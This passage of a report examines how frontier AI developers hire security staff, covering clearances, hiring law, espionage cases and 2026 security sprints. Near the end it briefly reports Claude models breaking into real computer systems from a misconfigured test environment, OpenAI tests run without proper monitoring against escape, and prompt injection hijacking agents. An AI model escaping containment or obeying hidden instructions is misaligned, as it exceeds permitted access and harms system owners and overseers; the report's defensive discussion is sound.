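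The United Kingdom, home to Google DeepMind's headquarters, also requires a sponsor. Its main levels are Security Check, which gives regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, for top-secret material. The biggest difference from the American system is that residence often matters more than citizenship. Candidates normally need about five years in the country for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. Foreign nationals can qualify, though some posts are open only to British citizens. A French engineer might be able to get a clearance after ten years in London, but couldn't get an ordinary American one after ten years in San Francisco on work visas.

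### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors to stop using them in Pentagon work.

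Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws. In August, a federal court in California set aside the designation made under a law that covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this law covers what a supplier does to its product, whatever the supplier's motive. The restrictions remain in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes. They apply only to Defense Department work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so other agencies can still buy from Anthropic.

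The designation applies to products and doesn't by itself cancel anyone's clearance. But clearances depend on a continuing need for access, and Pentagon contracts are the most obvious source of that need. Anthropic might find another sponsor, since according to White & Case's *FOCI Update*, the Pentagon is one of five US agencies responsible for industrial security. It is unclear how many cleared posts Anthropic had, because it reached classified networks partly through Palantir, a contractor with its own clearances.

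In March, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that the department was also concerned about Anthropic's reliance on people with links to China. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post report, describes this as one of the causes of the conflict. The appeals court's majority instead based its decision on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude.

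### Hiring law, export rules and visas

The US government may require citizenship for classified work, but a private employer usually can't require it for other work. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with four or more staff from rejecting protected applicants because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents (green card holders). Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens five years after they get the card. The law doesn't give this protection to people on temporary work visas.

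The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin, including against people on visas. A developer can generally refuse to sponsor any visas, but it can't reject an engineer because he is Chinese.

Both laws have exceptions for national security. An employer may restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The Civil Rights Act lets an employer reject someone who hasn't met a security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the post. The immigration law also lets an employer prefer a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen, but this is hard to rely on in senior hiring because two engineers with ten years' experience are rarely equally qualified.

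Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A company may need a licence to do this. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum.

| Applicant | Protected from rejection over citizenship status | Deemed-export rule applies | Can hold an ordinary US clearance |
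|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, by birth or naturalisation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permanent resident | Yes, unless he applies for citizenship too late | No | No |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer on a temporary work visa | No | Yes | No |

Employers that mistake the export rule for a citizenship requirement can be sued. In 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying. SpaceX had said that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in February 2025, so no court decided it.

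The export rule's coverage of model weights has changed with the administration. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of unpublished models trained with the most computing power to the list of controlled technology. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the January rule and not enforce it. That left weights without their own export control. Developers may still hold other controlled technology, such as chip designs that a hardware-security engineer has to examine.

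In September 2025, a presidential proclamation imposed a $100,000 fee on most new applications to bring a worker from abroad on an H-1B, the usual visa for engineers, for one year unless the president extended it. The fee is less than a tenth of what a listed developer would pay the senior engineer in the earlier pay example each year, so the developer could afford it. But most new H-1B applicants also have to win a place in an annual lottery.

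People with extraordinary ability can avoid the H-1B fee and lottery by getting an O-1 visa. This works well for researchers with famous papers, but incident responders whose best work is still secret will have more trouble proving their ability.

### Reserving a post for citizens

Suppose a developer in San Francisco wants a senior engineer to run the system that controls access to its model weights. The job involves no classified information or controlled technology. The applicants are a US citizen, a refugee from Iran, an Indian who got his green card two years ago and a Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa. The developer would like to consider only the citizen.

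The developer can't lawfully reject the refugee or the Indian candidate over citizenship status, because no law or contract requires a citizen for this post. It could probably refuse to take over the Chinese engineer's visa if it treated engineers from every country the same. Even that carries some legal risk, because some courts apply Section 1981, an older civil-rights law, to discrimination against non-citizens.

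If the developer wins a Pentagon contract that requires Secret clearances for the engineers who run this system, it may reserve those jobs for people who can get a clearance, which in practice means citizens. But it can't extend the requirement to the rest of the security department, whose work the contract doesn't cover. A developer that wants an all-citizen weight-security team would therefore need the government to require one.

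In both situations, the developer can ask every applicant about foreign contacts, debts and outside work, and reject anyone whose answers show a serious risk. It has to judge everyone's answers by the same standard. An American with an undisclosed consulting contract in Shenzhen should concern it more than an Indian who reports phoning his parents every week.

### The cases behind the demand for vetting

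In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft for stealing AI secrets to benefit China (Axios, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*, 2026). Google had hired him in 2019, and according to the Justice Department's indictment, he uploaded its files between about May 2022 and May 2023. Monitoring large uploads had a better chance of catching him than pre-employment checks, which would have had to predict something he did three years later.

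The OpenAI case is newer, and no court has decided it. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. In October, prosecutors charged one of its engineers, the Saudi citizen Abdulrahman Alfozan, with intercepting oral communications. He had joined OpenAI in July 2025 and had been a permanent resident since 2020, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

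Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, but later said they weren't aware of any evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. They also said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

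Two more cases involve technology companies' own staff. In February 2026, prosecutors charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, and accused them of moving confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Earlier, Saudi Arabia used Twitter employees to find its critics. One of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, was a dual US and Lebanese citizen, as Courthouse News reported in *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics*. A jury found him guilty of acting as a foreign agent, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

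| Case | Nationality or status of the accused | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI secrets | Chinese national | Convicted in January 2026 |
| OpenAI, recording device | Saudi citizen, US permanent resident | Pleaded not guilty, trial due in January 2027 |
| Google and chip companies, data sent to Iran | Three people whom the indictment describes as Iranian nationals: one also a US citizen, one a permanent resident, one on a student visa | Charged in February 2026 |
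| Twitter, critics of Saudi Arabia | One dual US and Lebanese citizen, one Saudi citizen | The dual citizen convicted in 2022, the Saudi left the country |

Poddar (2026), in *Silicon Valley engineers charged in Google trade secrets transfer to Iran*, gives the three engineers' immigration status. A citizens-only rule would not have excluded Abouammo or the engineer who had become a citizen. Alfozan had a US citizenship interview scheduled for 6 November 2026, so the rule might soon have stopped excluding him too. But everyone in the table had a tie to another country, so the cases also lend some support to concerns about foreign influence. The table can't show how many spies there are or what citizenships they hold, because it contains so few cases, and those are known only because investigators noticed something.

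Applicants who use false identities are a different problem, one Anthropic has warned investors about. North Korea has placed many workers in remote jobs at American companies using stolen identities. In 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. He passed the check because the identity he used belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 caught him when his new work computer began loading malware.

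A rule that favours citizens does nothing to stop applicants who use stolen American identities, and may encourage them by making an American identity more valuable to steal. Meeting candidates in person and checking them against their identity documents is a better defence. Developers that hire security staff for remote work have to arrange these meetings deliberately.

### Whether nationality is a useful test

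Frontier developers depend heavily on people from abroad. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, but gave no figures. Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that a significant number of its staff weren't US citizens, and that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. Where people studied is only a rough guide to their citizenship, and none of these figures is specific to security staff.

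The security department probably has a different mix of citizens and non-citizens. Former NSA and FBI staff are already US citizens, so a citizens-only rule would hardly affect their recruitment. It would exclude more of the infrastructure and hardware engineers, who make up most of the senior staff a developer needs. It would also exclude non-citizens who worked in signals intelligence at Britain's GCHQ or Israel's Unit 8200, and who may have the experience that RAND calls for at SL4.

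Some people in the technology industry want it to focus on hiring citizens anyway. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire repeated that argument after the OpenAI arrest, Infobae reported. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of extreme naivety about foreign espionage. Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, also called foreign nationals' access to AI companies' information a security threat, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. She pointed out that a spy can learn a lot from a company's plans and partners without stealing a model.

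The best argument for treating foreign nationals differently is that a government can threaten an engineer's parents if they live under its control, however loyal he is to his employer. If he grew up in Shanghai, American investigators also can't easily visit his old neighbours or trust the local police records.

But both problems come from where his family lives and where he used to live, which a new passport doesn't change. An American whose parents live in Shanghai may be under more pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California. Government vetting accounts for this by examining foreign ties as well as citizenship, but a rule based on nationality alone does not.

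*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) therefore argues for vetting based on individual risk, so that American developers can keep recruiting the world's best researchers. Mulligan went further and called foreign recruits a national strategic asset. OpenAI has an interest in hiring from anywhere, while Luckey has less to lose from a preference for citizens because his company depends on military customers.

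A hypothetical developer has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,500 are foreign nationals. Three employees are spies, including two of the foreign nationals. A randomly chosen foreign employee then has a 1 in 750 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 3,500 for a citizen. Nationality is informative here, since the risk is almost five times as high for foreign nationals. But if the developer dismissed all of them, it would lose 1,498 honest people and still employ a spy.

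For a single very sensitive post, the calculation looks less one-sided. If a theft would cost $10 billion and an undetected spy in the post would certainly succeed, the expected loss is about $13.3 million with a randomly chosen foreign national and $2.9 million with a citizen. The difference of over $10 million is far more than most engineers earn in a year. If vetting and monitoring stopped four out of five spies in both groups, the difference would fall to about $2.1 million. A much better engineer could easily be worth that, because he also protects the weights from outsiders.

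Nationality matters most when vetting is poor. The difference in risk between nationalities stays large if vetting works much worse for people who grew up in certain countries. But a foreign intelligence service can respond to a citizens-only rule by recruiting citizens, which would raise the risk in the group the developer trusts most.

Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that detects insider risks, told Mint that companies that verify someone's identity and then trust him can miss threats that develop over time. Nahum has a commercial interest in this view, but Ding had worked at Google for three years before the uploads, which supports it. The SL5 Standard's combination of repeat screening and intensive monitoring is meant for such cases.

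In September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would require AI companies doing business with the Pentagon to tell officials how they vet their staff. Companies could still hire foreign nationals, but a developer with weak vetting would have to disclose that to an important customer.

### Faster clearances and other ways to vet

The simplest reform would be for the government to meet its own targets. Processing Top Secret cases in 75 days instead of 220 would save almost five months per person. A developer could then get a new recruit cleared within the six months that the SL5 Task Force allows, if it already had a facility clearance.

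The government could also let frontier developers have security staff cleared before a crisis. They can't do this now because a company needs a classified contract before it can get a facility clearance, and it may not keep a reserve of cleared staff. An exception would let developers have, say, 30 senior defenders cleared in advance. But it would add cases to an already slow system, and agencies would have to decide which companies should qualify.

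The Department of Homeland Security has a programme that clears selected people at companies that run critical infrastructure to receive classified warnings without a classified contract. Extending it to more of the developers' security staff would be easier than creating a new system. Staff would usually have to read the material at a government site, which is inconvenient but good enough for occasional warnings.

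None of this helps an engineer who isn't a citizen. Mulligan has called for a fast track to citizenship for foreign AI workers, which would let more of them apply for clearances. Becoming citizens sooner wouldn't make them less of a security risk, so the government would need to vet them at least as carefully as before. Some would also have to give up their original nationality, because countries such as China don't allow dual citizenship, and people who plan to return home might refuse.

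For most weight-security posts, a developer needs to know whether a candidate is a risk, but the candidate doesn't need access to classified information. A government agency could check the candidate against its own intelligence and tell the developer only whether it had a concern. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 mentions help with vetting, which might take this form. Such a check would work for foreign nationals as well as citizens, and it wouldn't require a facility clearance. But an honest candidate could lose a job because of secret information they can't see or correct, so they would need a way to appeal.

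## Whether developers lacked candidates or put security second

Pay, clearances and the small number of experienced defenders only hinder a developer that is trying to hire. Critics, several of them former employees, say developers could have hired more senior security staff years earlier but chose to build models faster. If they are right, much of the apparent shortage arose because developers did not fund the positions.

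### What each explanation predicts

| | If candidates were scarce | If security came second | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay offers | Rise until candidates accept or the developer gives up | Stay near or below the going rate | Salary ranges, but not share grants |
| Time that posts stay open | Long, even if the developer decides quickly | No clear pattern, since the developer opens few posts | Very little |
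| Acceptance rates | Low, because candidates have better offers | Low, because candidates doubt they could change anything | Nothing |
| First security hires | The search starts early and succeeds late | The search starts late, often after a break-in | Some hiring dates, but rarely when the search began |

The salaries that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise in 2026 don't suggest that security comes second, but they are weak evidence of what either company offered in 2022. Listings are also a poor guide to how long posts stay open. Anthropic set no closing date for its senior software security post and reviews applications as they arrive, so it could hire several people through that one listing or none.

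A better test is how a developer handles security problems that don't require rare specialists. It can limit who reads a project's code, or fix a known vulnerability, without hiring a former NSA officer. A developer that lacks only senior candidates should do these things fairly quickly, while one that puts speed first will tend to postpone them too, because they take engineers' time and get in researchers' way. The test isn't perfect, since a very small team can fall behind on urgent repairs no matter how much its managers care about security.

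### The early searches

The oldest detailed account of a failed search comes from Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for work on AI risk. In February 2018, it began looking for a full-time security expert to help its grantees. It still hadn't found one when two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), described the search in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). Senior security professionals had told them it was a "seller's market", in which talented people could choose between large teams at big companies, with pay in six or seven figures.

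Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that work on catastrophic risks needed only about 3 to 15 security specialists at the time, mostly in AI. The security profession has millions of members, so the difficulty lay in the job, which carried little prestige and didn't match a recognised career step. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and was wary of giving a stranger access to sensitive information. A young AI developer making its first senior security hire would have faced some of the same problems.

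One reader commented that he had hired security consultants and found it no harder than other hiring. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy wanted a person who could think through unfamiliar threats, including attacks by states. Both could be right, because consultants sold ordinary security advice but not the rarer kind Open Philanthropy wanted.

In 2022, Anthropic's security team had two people, both working part-time. One was Jeffrey Ladish, who now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Ladish (2024) recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that he was also trying to draw more people into the field. By February 2024, the team had grown to a few dozen under Jason Clinton, with plans to double soon. Anthropic could evidently find people once it had an experienced leader and a budget. But Clinton also ran a reading group to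 train security engineers, which would have been less useful if enough trained engineers had been applying.

Other developers also had security leaders by May 2024, when *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024) brought together the heads of security at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Dane Stuckey's arrival at OpenAI that October was therefore not the company's first senior security appointment.

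Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave the simplest version of the scarcity explanation. In an older interview included in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), he said that demand for security people was "crazily out ahead of the supply", though he added that he was no expert on the field. He is married to Anthropic's president, as 80,000 Hours disclosed, so he was close to the problem but not a neutral observer.

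### The Gladstone interviews

However, developers' own staff told Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, that executives at some leading developers shut down researchers' calls for better security. Gladstone's founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, heard this while investigating the industry between 2022 and early 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) revisits those interviews and adds new ones.

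The brothers gave examples to The Washington Times (2024) without naming the companies. Staff took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. A security official told a colleague that his company wasn't worried about Chinese theft, because no model of similar quality had appeared in China. But that doesn't rule out theft, because a thief could keep a stolen model secret.

The official's remark suggests that a company may not hire people who understand spies because nobody there understands spies well enough to see the need, rather than because it lacks candidates or has deliberately chosen speed. Harris and Harris lean towards this view and say most executives underestimate what states can do. A former OpenAI researcher disagreed, telling them that OpenAI's leaders knew the danger and didn't care, because falling behind would hurt them more than bad security would. He said he was guessing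 and had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws. One gave people access they shouldn't have had, including to the weights of the company's most valuable model. He believed the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said that people had reported both flaws to managers and security staff, and that months passed without a fix. Testers had already found and recorded the second flaw, so OpenAI didn't need a rare specialist to discover it. The delay fits the view that security came second, though an overloaded team could also have caused it.

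These accounts are anonymous, and Gladstone found its sources partly through its own network of worried insiders. Gladstone also argues for closer government involvement in AI, and bad security at private companies would help its case. Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to the newspaper. Harris and Harris themselves reported that security had improved somewhat by 2025. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said many executives and staff wanted a better balance between making models more capable and dealing with their risks.

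### Ladish's argument about incentives

Ladish thinks developers' leaders could underinvest in security without being careless. In his view, a developer has good commercial reasons to reach SL3, and perhaps SL4, but not SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a developer's budget. A developer that spent that much would fall behind rivals that didn't, which he called a "tragedy of the commons".

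In simple terms, a security measure pays off for a developer only if

*q* × *L* > *C*,

where *q* is the reduction in the yearly chance of a theft, *L* is what a theft would cost the developer, and *C* is the yearly cost of the measure, including business lost by moving more slowly.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the measure cuts the annual chance of theft from 20 to 5 per cent, and that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion. The measure is then worth $750 million a year. A developer that slows down alone might lose $2 billion to faster rivals, so it does nothing. If every developer slowed down equally, customers couldn't switch to a faster rival, and each developer might lose only $300 million. All of them would then be better off with the measure, but none wants to adopt it first. The developer's calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the company.

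Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a 10 per cent slowdown might hurt one developer in competition with the others, but that the United States would be better off if they all accepted it.

For a successful developer, salaries are a small part of *C*. The larger part is the delay if security staff make researchers wait for approvals or work on an isolated network. A developer could therefore fill every security post and still refuse the controls that its new staff recommend.

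Aschenbrenner and Ladish both think incentives are only part of the problem. Aschenbrenner wrote that private companies lack expertise in attacks by states. Ladish said that governments employ the best attackers, that technology companies employ many of the best defenders, and that hiring laws limit how developers can screen candidates. He had left Anthropic in 2022 and made clear that he was describing the company from outside. He also said that his budget figure was a guess.

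### The warnings inside OpenAI

The most detailed evidence about priorities concerns OpenAI. In early 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a syndicated New York Times report. Executives told staff and the board but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

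Aschenbrenner later sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He called the dismissal political, but OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it. The company also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the break-in before he joined.

The complaints went back further, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that employees had taken such concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

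Their complaints were mostly about ordinary precautions. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of the people said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models, even though employees often modified these tools.

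OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and doesn't store the model weights in the shared repository. Futurism, summarising a Financial Times report, described fingerprint locks at OpenAI's offices, tighter limits on who may discuss new algorithms, and a stronger cybersecurity team.

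The reply describes OpenAI's security in 2026 but doesn't explain why regular reviews started so late. Reviewing every modified tool takes many hours of skilled work, so a lack of staff may partly explain the delay. But the company could have used its existing engineers to restrict access to code, and in August 2026 it moved existing engineers to security work.

Emails also provide evidence of a choice between security and speed. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, another syndicated New York Times report, describes 2026 emails in which two employees warned that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra protections followed. The newspaper saw the messages, so this evidence is stronger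 than a former employee's memory. OpenAI said it takes all such reports seriously, had slowed some development and recognised that it had to improve its security faster.

These emails concern the risk of a model escaping its test environment, not theft by a foreign state. They still show how executives weighed a release date against a security warning they could act on without hiring anyone.

Some of these accounts may come from the same group of people. Reuters gave the title of Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo as "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and a researcher at an unnamed developer told Gladstone that his colleagues joked about being the leading Chinese AI lab. Staff who talk to journalists are also probably more dissatisfied than those who don't, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

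### What a senior candidate wants to know

An experienced security specialist who reads these reports has to judge whether OpenAI would let him change anything. If spies steal a model while he is in charge, he can lose his reputation, even if executives had rejected the measure that would have stopped them. A developer known for overruling its security staff may therefore have to pay more for the same person, or settle for someone with fewer job options.

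A reader with security experience gave similar advice in response to Zabel and Muehlhauser's post. He valued his time at one start-up because he ran security for the whole company and learned how to get colleagues to follow good practices. But he wrote that most start-ups don't value security, and advised against joining one without strong signs that it does.

Candidates can't easily find out how much authority they would have. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions. A president's involvement could give the security chief the backing to overrule a research team, or it could leave the final decision with the president.

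Outside researchers, some of whom are possible recruits, form their own opinion of how seriously developers take security. In July 2026, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, who reported a different flaw, said that his report made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

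OpenAI has since tried to improve these relations. On 3 November, shortly after Reuters asked it for comment, the company announced that it was more than quadrupling its rewards for critical findings, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. It now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional ones.

Developers also have to keep their researchers happy. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to maintain an open research culture, partly to attract staff. Many researchers come from universities, where people discuss their work freely, and a developer that limits what they can discuss with colleagues may lose some to a rival that doesn't. A security specialist from a bank or an intelligence agency is used to such limits and may see their absence as a sign that the developer won't take security advice seriously, though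 some would find the job more attractive because there is more to fix.

Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, accepted a similar trade-off in 2024 when The New York Times asked about hiring foreign talent. He said the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and that this came with risks it had to work out.

First-hand accounts from security staff are rare. Ladish described Anthropic in 2022 as "a very nervous place to be emotionally", because the team was so far from stopping an attack by a state, but he didn't say that managers had blocked him. Candidates who turn a developer down seldom explain why in public. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the low priority given to security has driven away many senior defenders.

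### Choices that narrow the field

Some hiring criteria exclude qualified people regardless of how seriously a developer takes security. For its senior software security post, Anthropic looked for people who were "passionate about AI safety and alignment" and had supported fast-paced start-up engineering teams. These criteria could exclude someone who has spent 15 years at the NSA and has no start-up experience, or an excellent engineer at a bank who finds AI interesting but isn't passionate about its safety.

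Screening for commitment to the mission can also help a developer hire. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected people who worry about catastrophic risks to find such jobs more attractive than equally skilled people who don't, and to mind the drawbacks less. Suppose 100 engineers could do the job. If 20 of them care about the mission and half of those would accept an offer, the developer can hire ten. If one in ten of the other 80 would accept, the developer could hire eight more by dropping the requirement. The requirement therefore excludes almost half of the people the developer could hire, though those it does hire may be more loyal.

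Anthropic offered the post in New York, San Francisco and Seattle and expected staff to spend at least 25 per cent of their time in the office. That is about five working days in every four weeks, so an engineer living near Washington could commute to New York. Requiring five days a week in San Francisco would exclude many more people with families elsewhere. The job aggregator gentic.news lists another Anthropic post, in identity and access controls, as open to remote staff who travel.

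A developer that relaxed these criteria would show that it was short of candidates and wanted to fix that. But keeping them doesn't prove that it ranks security low, since it may have good reasons to want staff on site or to worry about hiring people who don't share its aims.

### How both can be true

A developer can hire at most as many people as it has funded posts for, and only if enough suitable candidates would accept. If it funds two posts when ten suitable candidates would accept, hiring is limited by the low priority it gives security. If it later funds 40 posts and only 25 candidates would accept, hiring is limited by the shortage of candidates. A developer could therefore be right in 2026 that it can't find enough people, even if its former employees are right that it wasn't looking in 2022.

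*F* and *A* also affect each other. A developer with no senior security staff has nobody who can explain to executives why it needs them, so *F* stays low. Karnofsky argued that leaders would find it harder to stay comfortable if many good security people worked at a developer and said its model wasn't safe. If the developer then gets a reputation for ignoring warnings, *A* falls too. Nobody gained experience in the posts it didn't open in 2022, so there are fewer experienced people to hire four years later.

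Anthropic's growth between 2022 and early 2024 suggests that its security hiring was at first limited mainly by the low priority it gave security, at least for ordinary security engineers. The same was probably true of OpenAI, where staff were asking for basic precautions before most of the industry had begun to look for counter-intelligence officers. For people with experience of state attackers, the limit may well be a shortage of candidates, now that several rich companies are bidding for them. There is much less evidence for either explanation at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose staff have said less in public.

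Developers could largely answer this question from their own records, which show when managers first requested each senior security post, when executives approved it, and how many candidates refused an offer and why. A post that took 18 months to approve and three to fill was held up mainly by the company's reluctance to create it. A shortage of candidates was the problem if approval took one month and recruitment took 18.

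## Security work done without new senior hires

While a senior security post is empty, a developer can move engineers from other projects to security work, change its systems so they need less monitoring, borrow outside specialists, or give some of the work to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI tried all of these in 2026, and each approach still took up experienced people's time.

### Engineers moved from other work

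By early April 2026, Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its newest model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves, such as editing code) on a scale that existing monitoring couldn't handle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company responded by temporarily moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

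If the 150 engineers stayed for three months, they did about 37 person-years of work. Most employers in the SANS survey need at least six months to fill one senior post, so hiring couldn't have produced that much work by the summer. The engineers also already knew Anthropic's systems. For example, before switching off an old internal service, someone has to find out who still depends on it, which is easier for an engineer who helped build it than for a former intelligence officer.

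Engineers new to security still need experienced people to direct them. If one experienced person can direct eight engineers, 150 engineers need about 19 such people, who then have less time for their own work. Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job, and most teams met them by early summer. It hasn't published the criteria. Choosing good ones takes judgement. For example, a team that has to remove every account's permanent access to customer data must deal with the difficult cases, which it might skip if it only had to close any 50 security tickets.

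The effort missed model evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems from a contractor's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally checked only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Another 150 engineers would not have prevented the incidents unless someone had included evaluations in the effort.

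In August, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, one source told Reuters in the report carried by NDTV. In November, OpenAI said that 25 per cent of its product engineers had taken part in its last security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Production engineers usually keep live systems running, while product engineers build features, so the two accounts may not describe the same people. It is also unclear whether the engineers all worked on security full-time.

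OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says the sprint involved more than 250 people and took precedence over everything except critical business operations. OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before it had finished listing its systems and their owners. It had probably known about many of these issues already, which supports the critics who say that a lack of attention delayed security work as much as a lack of experts did. Closing an issue doesn't always fix it, though. According to a note on a chart of the sprint's results in OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a finding marked as completed may not have been independently verified.

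Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Both companies did slow down for security for a while, but engineers eventually go back to their own work while new code and new accounts keep appearing. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that it was already planning its next sprint.

### Systems that need fewer defenders

One result of Anthropic's effort was that fewer people and programs had standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. Standing access works at any time, whether or not the person or program needs it. The alternative is to grant access for a particular task and withdraw it afterwards.

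Suppose 50 engineers have standing access to the weights. An intruder who steals one engineer's credentials can use them during any of the week's 168 hours, and the 50 accounts together have 8,400 hours of access. If each engineer instead gets access only for the two hours a week they need it, the total falls to 100 hours, about 1.2 per cent of the original. Investigators have far less activity to check, and any attempted access outside those hours is suspicious. An intruder can still wait for the approved hours, or persuade a colleague to approve a false request. The developer therefore still needs someone who can tell an unusual request from a dangerous one, including overnight when a training run has failed.

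Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Analysts then mainly have to control a list of permitted destinations, rather than find a theft among a huge number of legitimate connections. Choosing those destinations is difficult because if the list includes a public file-storage service, a thief may be able to open an account there and send himself the weights.

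Secure defaults let ordinary engineers benefit from a specialist's work without having to understand it. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton explains how this works when an AI model writes most of the code. The security team puts its rules in instruction files that Claude reads. When an agent finds a new type of bug, the team updates the relevant file so that future code avoids it. Engineers write code on remote machines that can contact only approved services, which limits the damage if hidden instructions in a web page or document take over an agent. Staff without technical training get a prompt to host their applications on a platform that the company controls.

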